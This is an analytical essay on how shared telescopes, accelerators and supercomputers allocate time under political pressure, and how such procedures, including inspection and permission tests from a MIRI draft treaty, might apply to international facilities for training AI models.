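The department also pays research teams through Genesis, and chose 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the main call, small teams can get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams can get roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

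The terms for Genesis grants are narrower than INCITE's. An American institution must lead each team, though foreign partners may join, and the large teams must include at least one company and one national laboratory or DOE research facility. A Canadian university could lead an INCITE project on Frontier but not a Genesis project. The two sets of rules don't conflict, because the grants pay for research rather than machine time, but the grants will affect which teams have the staff and money to use a large allocation.

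In April 2026 the department added "availability of computational resources" to the call's programme policy factors, which officials use after expert review to choose among applications on grounds other than scientific merit. A well-graded project could now be refused a grant because the computer it needs is full. This is sensible up to a point, since a team without a machine would waste the money. But the department also controls much of the supply. If it reserves a machine for one kind of work, it can make other kinds look impractical, and their low success rate would then appear to result from a shortage.

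### The 2025 order on federal grants

An executive order that Trump signed on 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, goes further in limiting reviewers' authority. It requires each agency to appoint a senior official to review new funding calls and awards for consistency with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Awards must, where relevant, advance the president's policy priorities. The order covers grants, not supercomputer time, so it doesn't change who ranks INCITE proposals.

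Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Under the order, senior appointees must use their own judgement and may not routinely defer to reviewers' recommendations or treat them as binding in practice. The order also directs agencies to write grant terms that let them end an award early if it no longer serves their priorities.

The administration argued that agencies had spent public money on projects that did harm or had little value to taxpayers. Its examples included drag shows in Ecuador and research at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. It also complained that applications had become so complicated that they favoured institutions able to hire specialists to write them. This last complaint is fair, and telescope applicants would recognise it, but simpler forms would address it more directly than political review.

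Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned that political appointees could come between patients and promising cancer trials. Other critics expected delays, because a few appointees would have to check thousands of awards on subjects they didn't know. Supporters can answer, correctly, that elected governments are entitled to set research priorities and that officials already had the final say on most grants. But officials who usually accept the experts' ranking have to explain any exception, whereas the order makes it improper to accept the ranking routinely.

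In November 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, the score cut-offs that many of them had used to decide which applications to fund. Institutes now weigh reviewers' scores together with the agency's priorities and other factors, such as how funding is spread across the country. The agency said this would make decisions more consistent, but it also makes it harder for applicants to tell whether they lost on merit.

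ALCC has worked in a broadly similar way for years. Its officials weigh reviewers' advice against the department's priorities, but they include programme managers who know the research, and the department also runs INCITE, a larger competition in which those priorities carry less weight. If the order applies to all of an agency's awards, scientists who depend on its grants have no such alternative within that agency.

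The order can still affect supercomputing indirectly. INCITE awards computer time but doesn't pay salaries, and it expects applicants to have staff ready to do the work. If an agency ends a team's grant halfway through the year, the team may keep its million node-hours on Frontier but have nobody left to use them.

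## Where governments can override a scientific ranking

The 2025 order on US grants is unusual because it interferes with the ranking itself, by telling officials not to defer routinely to reviewers. Governments that share a telescope, an accelerator or a supercomputer usually exert their influence before the ranking, by deciding who may apply, how much time each country is owed and which projects need not compete. They can also intervene afterwards, when the ranked list needs approval or when relations with a partner deteriorate.

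| Facility | Who may apply | How time is shared | Reserved route | Who approves the list | Who can lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | anyone | minimums for Europe and Canada | director's time | STScI director | China-linked teams, but only to US funding |
| ALMA | anyone | fixed regional shares | some of Europe's hours, for instrument builders | director, then the four regions | applicants who fake an affiliation |
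| Gemini | applicants through partner countries | fixed partner shares | director's time | director, on a committee's advice | countries that stop paying |
| ESO | anyone, with separate rules for non-members | merit, with 10% for Chile | director's time | Director General | applicants who skip their reviews |
| ILL | teams mostly from member countries | merit, then a small national correction | director's time | management | countries above their share, slightly |
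| ESRF | open, with national balance considered | merit, then a correction | beamlines that outside groups run | management | countries far above their share |
| CERN | international teams | no national shares | none by country | Research Board | institutes, by Council vote |
| ITER | members' scientists | by contribution, hours undefined | none agreed yet | Council, for the yearly programme | no member without its own consent |
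| EuroHPC | Europe and associated countries | by money paid | strategic, emergency and defence work | Governing Board | users who break the rules |
| AI gigafactories | as EuroHPC for the EU's hours, customers for the rest | by money paid | strategic and security work | each holder for its own hours | foreign customers who fail to get approval |
| Frontier and Aurora | anyone, for INCITE | by programme | ALCC and directors' time | centre managers or DOE officials | any project DOE refuses |

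The column on final approval does not reliably show how much political influence governments have. Officials approve EuroHPC's lists, apparently without changing them. CERN's member states leave the choice of experiments to the laboratory, but they still affected who could take part by removing the Russian institutes.

Applicants to the ESRF and CERN can lose out because of where they work, even if their proposal is good, whereas applicants to ALMA and ESO can lose out for something they did.

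### A German telescope on a Russian spacecraft

A government that breaks with a partner may have to give up its own instrument. eROSITA, an X-ray telescope that the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics developed to map the whole sky, went into space in 2019 on the Russian spacecraft Spektr-RG. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that the German Aerospace Center intended to switch the telescope off, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos itself may switch on eROSITA telescope, turned off at Germany's request* (2022). Republic World (2022) reported that eROSITA had finished four of its eight planned surveys. Each survey took six months, so Germany was putting two years of observing on hold for a reason unrelated to astronomy.

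That June, Rogozin announced that Russia would restart the telescope without Germany's agreement, according to DW's *Russia plans to restart German telescope unilaterally* (2022). He said Russian specialists insisted on continuing. But Rashid Sunyaev, the Russian astrophysicist who directed the mission's science, warned that acting alone could break the instrument and would deepen the mistrust between the two sides.

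Both camps presumably wanted the data, but they disagreed about whether Russia could safely run a machine without the people who built it, and whether it should try. Rogozin didn't name the specialists, so it is hard to know how widely Russian scientists shared Sunyaev's view. The host of a shared AI facility would find it technically easier to operate without its partners, because many other engineers know how to run standard AI chips.

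German astronomers kept publishing after the shutdown. In summer 2026 the German consortium released a catalogue of about 1.9 million point-like X-ray sources and 64,000 larger ones, almost double the number in its first release. Williams (2026) reports in *eROSITA's Second Data Release Catalog Delivering the Most Comprehensive High-Energy Census* that the catalogue came from the mission's first 556 days. A government that halts a survey can thus leave its scientists with years of data to analyse, and most of the scientific loss comes long after the political decision.

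### The Wolf Amendment

Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has renewed it every year since. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises the work or the FBI certifies that it poses no risk to national security. Projects that include other countries are generally allowed. The House Select Committee on China, in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), counted fewer than 50 certifications.

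Since February 2021, NASA has interpreted the restriction more broadly, counting Chinese universities as part of "China or a Chinese-owned company" in its guidance for applicants. The law's wording doesn't directly support this interpretation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

In 2013 a NASA centre barred Chinese nationals from a conference on the Kepler space telescope, and some American astronomers boycotted it. Frank Wolf, the congressman who wrote the law NASA was applying, pointed out that it didn't cover multilateral conferences like this one. NASA admitted its mistake and reversed the ban.

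In September 2025 NASA restricted Chinese nationals much more broadly, including those with valid US visas. The agency said it did so to protect the security of its work, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025). The Texas broadcaster KVIA reported that Chinese nationals could no longer enter NASA sites, join video calls with NASA colleagues, use the agency's supercomputers or attend meetings it funded, even online.

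In August 2026, STScI announced that it had blocked users in China from three online platforms where astronomers can analyse data on the institute's computers (STScI, 2026). Users in China can still access its data archive.

American institutions now apply three tests for access, none of which considers the quality of a proposal. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains that the law covers affiliation with Chinese institutions, not citizenship. NASA's 2025 restrictions depend on nationality, and STScI's depend on location. An American working in Shanghai can't use STScI's platforms, but a Chinese citizen on a visa at an American university can use them and still may not enter a NASA building.

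Moon rocks have led to an exception. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back 1,731 grams of lunar material in 2020, including rock about a billion years younger than the American and Soviet samples. In 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply for some of it. According to SpaceNews, NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply. China received 24 proposals and chose seven institutions, including Brown and Stony Brook universities in the United States. Science (2025) reported that the two universities paid for the work themselves because NASA is banned from funding bilateral work with China.

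Even with the exception, Chinese researchers could not get NASA's Moon samples. China also distributed some of its samples outside the competition. A French team that won one sample received two more that President Xi Jinping had given to President Emmanuel Macron. In 2024 a senior Chinese space official again blamed the Wolf Amendment for blocking cooperation, this time over samples from the far side of the Moon (see PBS's *China says U.S. should 'remove obstacles' to allow scientists of all nations* (2024)).

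Defenders of the amendment argue that China's civilian and military space programmes are so closely linked that cooperation with one helps the other. The House committee found hundreds of papers from the past decade that acknowledged NASA support and appeared to involve bilateral work with Chinese institutions, including some linked to defence. These papers are a reasonable basis for an investigation, but they don't show that sensitive knowledge leaked. Ropes & Gray note that a researcher may have done the work in the United States and moved to a Chinese university before the paper came out.

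### Testing whether merit review resists pressure

The claim that merit review resists political pressure can mean that officials leave expert rankings alone, or that experts decide which science gets done. Recorded departures from rankings would be evidence against the first claim. Changes in eligibility and growth in reserved routes would weaken the second even if officials followed every ranking, because both affect which science gets done.

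Unplanned departures from the ranking seem to be rare. Webb's director seems to have made no changes to the Cycle 5 list, and EuroHPC's Board has approved selections from about 20 rounds of its two main competitions with no known changes. But a Board with an independent 5% chance of changing each list would still leave all 20 unchanged more than a third of the time.

Planned departures from the scientific ranking are common. The ILL's national correction and ALMA's regional shares both move a small part of the time between countries or regions. This is not usually seen as overruling the experts, because the members agreed to the rules beforehand, but it is still a political choice that puts some lower-ranked work ahead of higher-ranked work.

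Eligibility has changed a lot, mostly for political reasons. Besides the exclusions at CERN and NASA, the US National Science Foundation said in July 2026 that it would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). Counts of overruled rankings don't include the scientists affected. If a country's researchers used to win 10 of 100 places and can no longer apply, the panel fills all 100 from the remaining applicants, and no ranking is overruled.

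Reserved routes have grown at supercomputers but not clearly at telescopes. EuroHPC now grants strategic access for language models as well as climate simulation, and INCITE's share is smaller than the DOE once planned. But the machines have become much more powerful, so scientists in open competition may still get more computing than before.

The first version of the claim therefore holds up fairly well, as far as outsiders can check, but the second doesn't. Experts usually rank the proposals they receive, but governments decide which proposals reach them and how much time is left to allocate.

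### Why officials rarely overrule panels

Governments may seldom overrule panels because they have already set the limits within which the panels rank proposals. A minister who can exclude a rival's institutes, guarantee a national share or declare a project strategic has little reason to dispute the reviewers' ranking. Another possible explanation is that ministers don't care about the ranking. Under either explanation, overrulings would be rare in ordinary years, so the useful cases are those in which governments did care how proposals ranked.

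In those cases governments mostly changed the limits. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's members changed who could take part but not how the Research Board chose experiments. European governments that wanted their own language models granted time as a strategic award. NASA certified an exception for American scientists who wanted Chinese Moon samples. This fits the hypothesis better than indifference does, but there are too few episodes to settle it.

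The American grants dispute is a counterexample, because the White House already had a lot of influence over research priorities but still wanted more control over individual awards. In May 2026 it proposed a rule that would let political appointees override reviewers, and Congress has blocked it until 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from AIBS, a biologists' association.

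Part of the explanation may be that Congress writes the laws and budgets that set the limits, while the administration controls the officials who make the awards. Someone who can't change those limits has more reason to try to influence the ranking. At a facility shared by several countries, a member that keeps losing votes on eligibility or shares might start choosing compliant reviewers or pressuring the ones it has.

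EuroHPC may soon provide a better test of the hypothesis. Its two known strategic projects may already reach the 10 percent ceiling on some machines. If another government-backed project requests time there, the Board will have to refuse it, raise the ceiling or send the project through open competition. The hypothesis predicts that the Board will raise the ceiling.

### What restrains governments

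The best reply is that shared facilities also limit how governments use their powers. Reviewers can't favour or punish a country if they don't know which country a proposal comes from. Published results make interference embarrassing, and members that need one another's money, parts or expertise have a reason not to cheat.

Webb's Cycle 5 results are good evidence for anonymous review. Proposals led from China had a success rate of 16 percent, compared with 9 percent for all proposals. The difference could easily be luck, but it doesn't look like a penalty. NASA paid for most of the telescope and is barely allowed to work with China, yet scientists there received time and the director approved the result. Congress could end this by changing who may apply, and anonymous review could not prevent that.

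Publicity has also worked against government overrides, at least for a while. The Kepler boycott helped embarrass NASA into reversing its ban, and the proposed grants rule drew nearly half a million comments before Congress delayed it. But publicity only works when there is something to publicize, and EuroHPC can grant time for defence without a public vote, just as a head of state can give away Moon rocks. Publicity also tends to be less effective when the public agrees with the restriction, as many Europeans did in Russia's case.

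The evidence on whether mutual need protects scientific cooperation is mixed. Countries that need each other lose more by ending cooperation, but some governments accept those losses. Mutual need probably helped to keep Russia in ITER, and the uniqueness of the Chang'e-5 samples helps explain why NASA made an exception for China, which it normally avoids. But Germany gave up half of a planned sky survey, and CERN's members accepted the loss of equipment that Russia had promised. The US government has also proposed a grants rule that physicists warn would shut Americans out of major discoveries (Song, 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*).

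These restraints protect individual rankings better than they protect a country's membership. An official who moves one proposal up a list takes a risk for a small gain. A government that excludes a rival country acts openly, often with public support, and may accept the scientific loss for the sake of a principle.

### Work that never reached a panel

Even the good record on rankings comes from projects that governments were willing to let outsiders judge. States have mostly kept the work they considered decisive out of shared facilities. The United States simulates nuclear weapons on separate classified machines, and CERN and ITER accept only civilian work. The leading AI companies also train their models in data centres where no allocation panel has authority.

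A low average rate of interference is weak evidence about how governments treat the most important requests, whether or not the facility's record includes them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments interfere with 1 percent of 980 ordinary requests and 50 percent of 20 decisive ones. If they keep the decisive requests elsewhere, the facility records about 10 cases of interference in 980, or 1 percent. If they bring everything to the facility, it records about 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. An annual report could fairly describe either rate as rare, even though governments would have interfered with half of the decisions that mattered to them.

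The rise of AI offers a partial test of whether governments take work away from expert panels as it becomes more important, because AI became strategically important while some of these facilities were already running. OpenEuroLLM moved from open competition to EuroHPC's strategic route, and the DOE kept its AI machine Lux out of INCITE and ALCC. Officials could reasonably say that ordinary competitions were too slow for AI, and both EuroHPC and INCITE still send many AI projects to expert reviewers. But both decisions are consistent with governments relying less on panels as the work grows in importance.

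Governments have interfered even with work of little strategic value, which makes the selection problem harder to dismiss. An X-ray map of distant black holes and a conference about planets around other stars have little obvious military use, but both were drawn into disputes between states because of who was taking part. Rivals sharing an AI facility would bring the same disputes, and their workloads would matter far more to each side.

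## Using these procedures to decide which AI work may run

An AI facility shared by rivals would have to forbid some work as well as rank the rest. Several groups have proposed pooling or monitoring AI chips, but most of their plans give far more detail about who would own or govern the machines than about who would approve a particular job.

### Who would approve the work

The most detailed approval rules are in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be housed in a declared, monitored facility. The rules for training a model depend on how many basic arithmetic operations the training uses.

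| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| below 10²² | no approval needed | up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | a week to two years |
| above 10²⁴ | banned, with a few exceptions | more than two years |

Before a run in the middle band, the government responsible would give a new international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector could refuse the run or demand changes. The article on training sets no deadline for their answer and doesn't require reasons.

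The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an Executive Council would supervise the body and decide unanimously. The Council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto the body's decisions.

These limits are very strict by current standards. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, ten times the ban's threshold. On chips as fast as H100s, a company that spent all 5,000 GPU hours of EuroHPC's small Playground award on one training run would pass 10²² operations and need both inspectors' signatures. EuroHPC's largest award for companies, 2.4 million hours, would be enough for a run more than eight times the ban's threshold.

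The draft's training rules don't rank permitted jobs. Large data centres could stay privately owned, so if two approved runs needed the same chips, the owner would presumably choose between them.

*Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European research institute from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives experts and managers a larger role. Each new programme director would spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. The panel would then recommend whether to go ahead, and the institute's leadership would decide and assign the programme to a higher or lower security tier. National representatives, with votes partly weighted by investment, would decide only major questions such as whether to scale up or release a model. CFG wants to keep them out of daily decisions because countries with a lot of influence over programme funding might favour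 their own industries.

CFG would also reserve at least 25 percent of spending on computing and staff for foundational research. Its chapters on research and governance contain no rule for dividing the rest of the computing among programmes.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that middle powers train advanced models together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access and licences in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the project without long rounds of consensus, but the plan includes no body to approve jobs and no criteria for approving them. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, suggests pooling only the training. Each country would run the finished models on its own machines, which a joint review of training would not cover.

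*Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) makes a more modest proposal: giving the EU's AI Office its own computing budget, mostly to pass on to academics and independent evaluators who test advanced models. The proposal doesn't specify how the office should choose among applicants, so its officials would have roughly as much freedom as a telescope director has over discretionary time.

Approval could also stay with national governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests domestic rules that could include advance approval and reports on how data centres are used, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor them. Companies would probably accept this more readily than foreign inspectors with a veto, but each government would be judging its own national champions.

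### Hidden purposes and secret designs

Scientific facilities mostly trust applicants to describe their work truthfully, which fails when an applicant wants to hide a project. EuroHPC's audits of hours help a little. CERN's comparison of requests with past use would also help a little, because it could expose a company that asked for far more computing than its stated project needed.

Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors rerun some of the jobs operators declare and compare the results. Suppose a company uses 5 percent of its sessions for undeclared work, and inspectors rerun 50 sessions chosen at random. If a rerun always exposes a false declaration, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. With ten reruns, it would be about 40 percent.

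Rerunning a job shows what computation the chips performed, but not its purpose. For example, a company may truthfully declare that it is training a model on protein data, but the finished model could help design either a medicine or a toxin.

Giving inspectors more to read increases what they can leak. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI companies protect their work mainly through trade secrets, not patents. Distributed peer review, as used by ALMA and ESO, would be the worst choice for such companies because it sends each proposal to about ten competing applicants. The closed sessions in which CERN's experiments explain their computing needs are a better model, since few people see the details.

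Scher and colleagues would limit inspectors to supervised, logged access and forbid them to take away data or storage devices, but an inspector could still remember a good idea. The approved list of techniques reduces this risk through a drastic restriction: companies can't use secret new methods in monitored runs.

State secrets are harder to accommodate. The US Department of Energy uses separate machines for nuclear weapons work, but doing the same for secret AI work would put it beyond the reach of inspectors. The MIRI draft would keep sensitive sites under monitoring, but with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Armies might accept that, but the sites where governments have the most to hide would then have the fewest human inspectors. Scher and colleagues also concede that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if members considered it unfair.

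### Reviewers who work for rivals

Many of the people best able to judge a large training run work for companies that carry them out. Observatories can exclude reviewers with a conflict of interest because hundreds of other astronomers remain. If eight companies shared an AI facility, excluding the applicant's competitors might leave few people with recent experience of such runs.

CERN's scrutiny group for computing requests, which is independent of the experiments' management, is a better model. An AI facility could employ permanent reviewers whom all members pay, and bar them from joining an applicant for a year or two after they leave. Recruiting them would be difficult because companies can pay more. CFG says the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract technical talent, although Britain's AI Safety Institute did better by getting past bureaucratic obstacles.

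Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors will be partisan and require two from opposing sides to agree. Suppose each inspector approves 20 percent of dangerous runs and refuses 20 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous run only 4 percent of the time, but at least one will refuse a safe run 36 percent of the time. In practice, two inspectors who read the same file will miss some of the same dangers, so they would approve more than 4 percent of dangerous runs.

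Requiring two signatures makes sense if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. But it does not stop an inspector from refusing a safe run to hold back a rival.

### Quick answers about work that keeps changing

Reviews that take months, as at INCITE and in EuroHPC's ordinary competitions, are too slow for a developer who revises plans every few weeks. CFG's three-month preparation period suits a five-to-seven-year programme but would also be too long for each training run. Reviewers for EuroHPC's fastest AI modes and the American COVID-19 consortium could answer within days, but they never had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to train.

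Leaving chips idle during a review is expensive. At an illustrative 2 euros per chip hour, idling 10,000 chips for two weeks would cost 6.7 million euros. A facility can avoid most of that cost by running smaller approved jobs during the review. It can also save its reviewers' time by sorting requests by size, as EuroHPC does, and by presuming that familiar kinds of work are acceptable, as the MIRI draft allows. Reviewers could then spend weeks on the few largest or most unusual runs.

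Approving a long training run also settles less than approving telescope time, because developers adjust the run's data and settings as problems appear, while Webb's reviewers accept or reject a fixed plan. A report like the one EuroHPC requires within three months of a project's end would come too late to catch a dangerous change.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would agree in advance on a set of small changes, and the developer would report each one when making it. The body could also ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Approval of a large run could depend on a small trial, as in EUROfusion's staged experiments. But some abilities might appear only at full scale, so inspectors would still need the power to pause the large run.

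A model can also become more dangerous through the way people use it after training. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement looks out of date now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A permission test written today would also have to cover large groups of trained models doing AI research, since that work may not require a large training run.

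### Harm to people outside the facility

A wrongly approved AI model could harm people who have no connection with the facility. Merit scores handle such risks badly because a strength in one area can offset a danger in another. On EuroHPC's three criteria, for example, a project that lost two points for impact because it was dangerous could score 5, 3 and 5 and rank above a harmless project that scored 4 on all three.

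Bas and Acelas want EuroHPC's reviewers to assess risk as part of a project's impact and to check that the risk is acceptable. The second check protects outsiders only if a project that fails it can't run, whatever its score. The separate safety review at the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre, works this way, although people understand laboratory hazards much better than those of AI.

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on ability but settled for limits on the number of training operations, which inspectors can measure. That number becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to a third each year, so after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that previously needed nine times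 as many.

The limit would therefore have to fall over time. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Because the Council's approval must be unanimous, either the United States or China could restore the higher limit by withholding its consent.

### When inspectors refuse A's best project

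Refusing one member's request can help its rivals. In this example, members A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 of a facility's 100 units. Their requests, in order of merit, are A1 (40 units), B1 (30), A2 (30), B2 (20) and C1 (20). The table shows what each member receives if inspectors permit every request and if they refuse only A1.

| Rule | A1 | A's units | B's units | C's units | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
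| Pure ranking | allowed | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure ranking | refused | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Strict shares | allowed | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Strict shares | refused | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Under pure ranking, refusing A1 frees 40 units, and B2 and C1 take 20 each. An inspector from B might sincerely believe that A1 is dangerous, but A would have good reason to doubt the inspector's sincerity. Under strict shares, A2 takes 30 of A's 50 units, and B and C receive what they would have had anyway. The main argument for separating permission from the competition for time is that A is more likely to trust a refusal that gives B and C no extra time.

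If members compete for any of the same hours, inspectors should decide whether to permit each project before the experts rank any of them. Webb's practice of leaving technical checks until after the ranking would be unwise here, because an inspector who had seen the ranking would know whose project a refusal would help.

Strict shares leave more chips idle. After A1 is refused, 20 units go unused, exactly enough for B2. But B2 could not have run on the 10 units that were idle before the refusal, so giving it the 20 would again reward B for A1's refusal. B could give A 20 units next year in return, but in a fast-moving field B might still gain a lot by getting its results a year earlier.

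A safer choice would be to offer the spare time to people who don't work for any of the members, such as the independent evaluators Bas and Acelas want to support. Some useful academic projects are small enough to fit into almost any gap. Bas and Acelas note that researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca in three hours on eight GPUs.

A would still have paid for 50 units and received only 30. The facility can't return the missing 20 the following year without taking them from B or C, but it could refund A from a common fund. Charging the refund to whichever member refused the run would discourage members from refusing out of spite, but also from stopping dangerous work.

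### A review built from existing parts

A facility could combine these practices as follows:

1. Members agree on fixed shares before anyone applies, as they do at ALMA and EuroHPC.
2. Every request above a certain size has to pass a published permission test covering scale, methods, data and safeguards. Inspectors answer by a deadline, and if they refuse they must name the condition that the request failed. If they miss the deadline, the request goes to a senior body and cannot run in the meantime.
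3. Each member's experts rank its permitted requests, as Gemini's national committees do, but all members use the same grading scale.
4. A government can move a strategic project ahead of that ranking, up to a published ceiling on hours. The project must still pass the permission test, and partners receive a count of the hours even when the work is secret.
5. Auditors count the hours, inspectors compare the jobs with what they approved, and the facility takes back time that users leave idle, as the Department of Energy does in ALCC.

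Ranking within shares has an advantage for AI that it doesn't have for astronomy. Only A's experts would need to read A's proposals closely enough to judge their merit, so foreign inspectors would see only what the permission test required. The common scale would be less reliable than ALMA's because different people would apply it in each country, but members could still use it to see large gaps in quality.

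EuroHPC's strategic ceiling of 10 percent would need adapting. It suits a climate project that needs a modest amount of time every year. In the example, 10 percent of each share would be 5 units for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, but the smallest request is for 20. A would have to save its allowance for four years to run one project of that size. Members could set a higher ceiling, or vote to lend hours to a large project that they all considered urgent.

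Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a voting rule that might help with such loans. Intelsat ran the first global system of communications satellites, and the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes. Important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5 percent of the votes. For some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, this threshold fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. An AI facility could use a falling threshold when delay is the main danger. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether a run may go ahead, because supporters of a dangerous run could lower the threshold by waiting.

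For years, scientific facilities have used shares, expert ranking, strategic routes and audits of hours. But members would depend most on the permission test and the inspection of AI jobs, which no shared scientific facility has tried. Both come mainly from a draft treaty modelled on arms control.

### Where the procedure could fail

Dividing a shared machine into national shares could defeat the purpose of pooling resources. Abecassis and colleagues want to pool them because they expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had the combined computing power of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. If those six countries divided it equally, a run that would take three months on the whole pool would take 18 months on one country's share.

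Countries that want to build one model together should therefore copy CERN and ITER, whose members agree on a joint programme and share the results. Fixed shares are better for rivals that accept common inspection but run separate projects. In a joint programme, however, every member wants the model, so none has much reason to object to it. CFG's plan for independent experts to audit safety would matter more there than at a facility where rivals look for faults in one another's work.

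Rivals would also still have a reason to refuse A1 under strict shares. B would gain no hours, but A's best project would stop, and B might value that more than another 20 units. The threat of retaliation would restrain B, since A could refuse B1 in return. It would restrain C less, because C has only one project to lose, and it is the weakest of the five.

Inspectors must name the condition in the published test that A1 failed, which limits this temptation. But if the test is precise enough to constrain a hostile inspector, a clever developer can also see how to get around it, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. A general clause for unforeseen dangers would again give a hostile inspector an excuse to refuse. A narrow test seems better for medium-sized runs, where a mistake is less likely to be disastrous. For the largest runs, giving inspectors more discretion is probably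 worth some unfair refusals.

These procedures bind A only if it can't run A1 elsewhere. In a voluntary pool, A could move the project to its own data centre, and the main effect of the refusal would be that A's partners couldn't monitor it. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Any refusal would then apply everywhere, even if it was mistaken or abusive.

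They admit that governments could misuse central facilities and the monitoring of training for authoritarian ends. They answer that the present course is riskier because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their answer is convincing only to people who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. People who doubt that would see a large and certain increase in state power to protect against something that may not happen.
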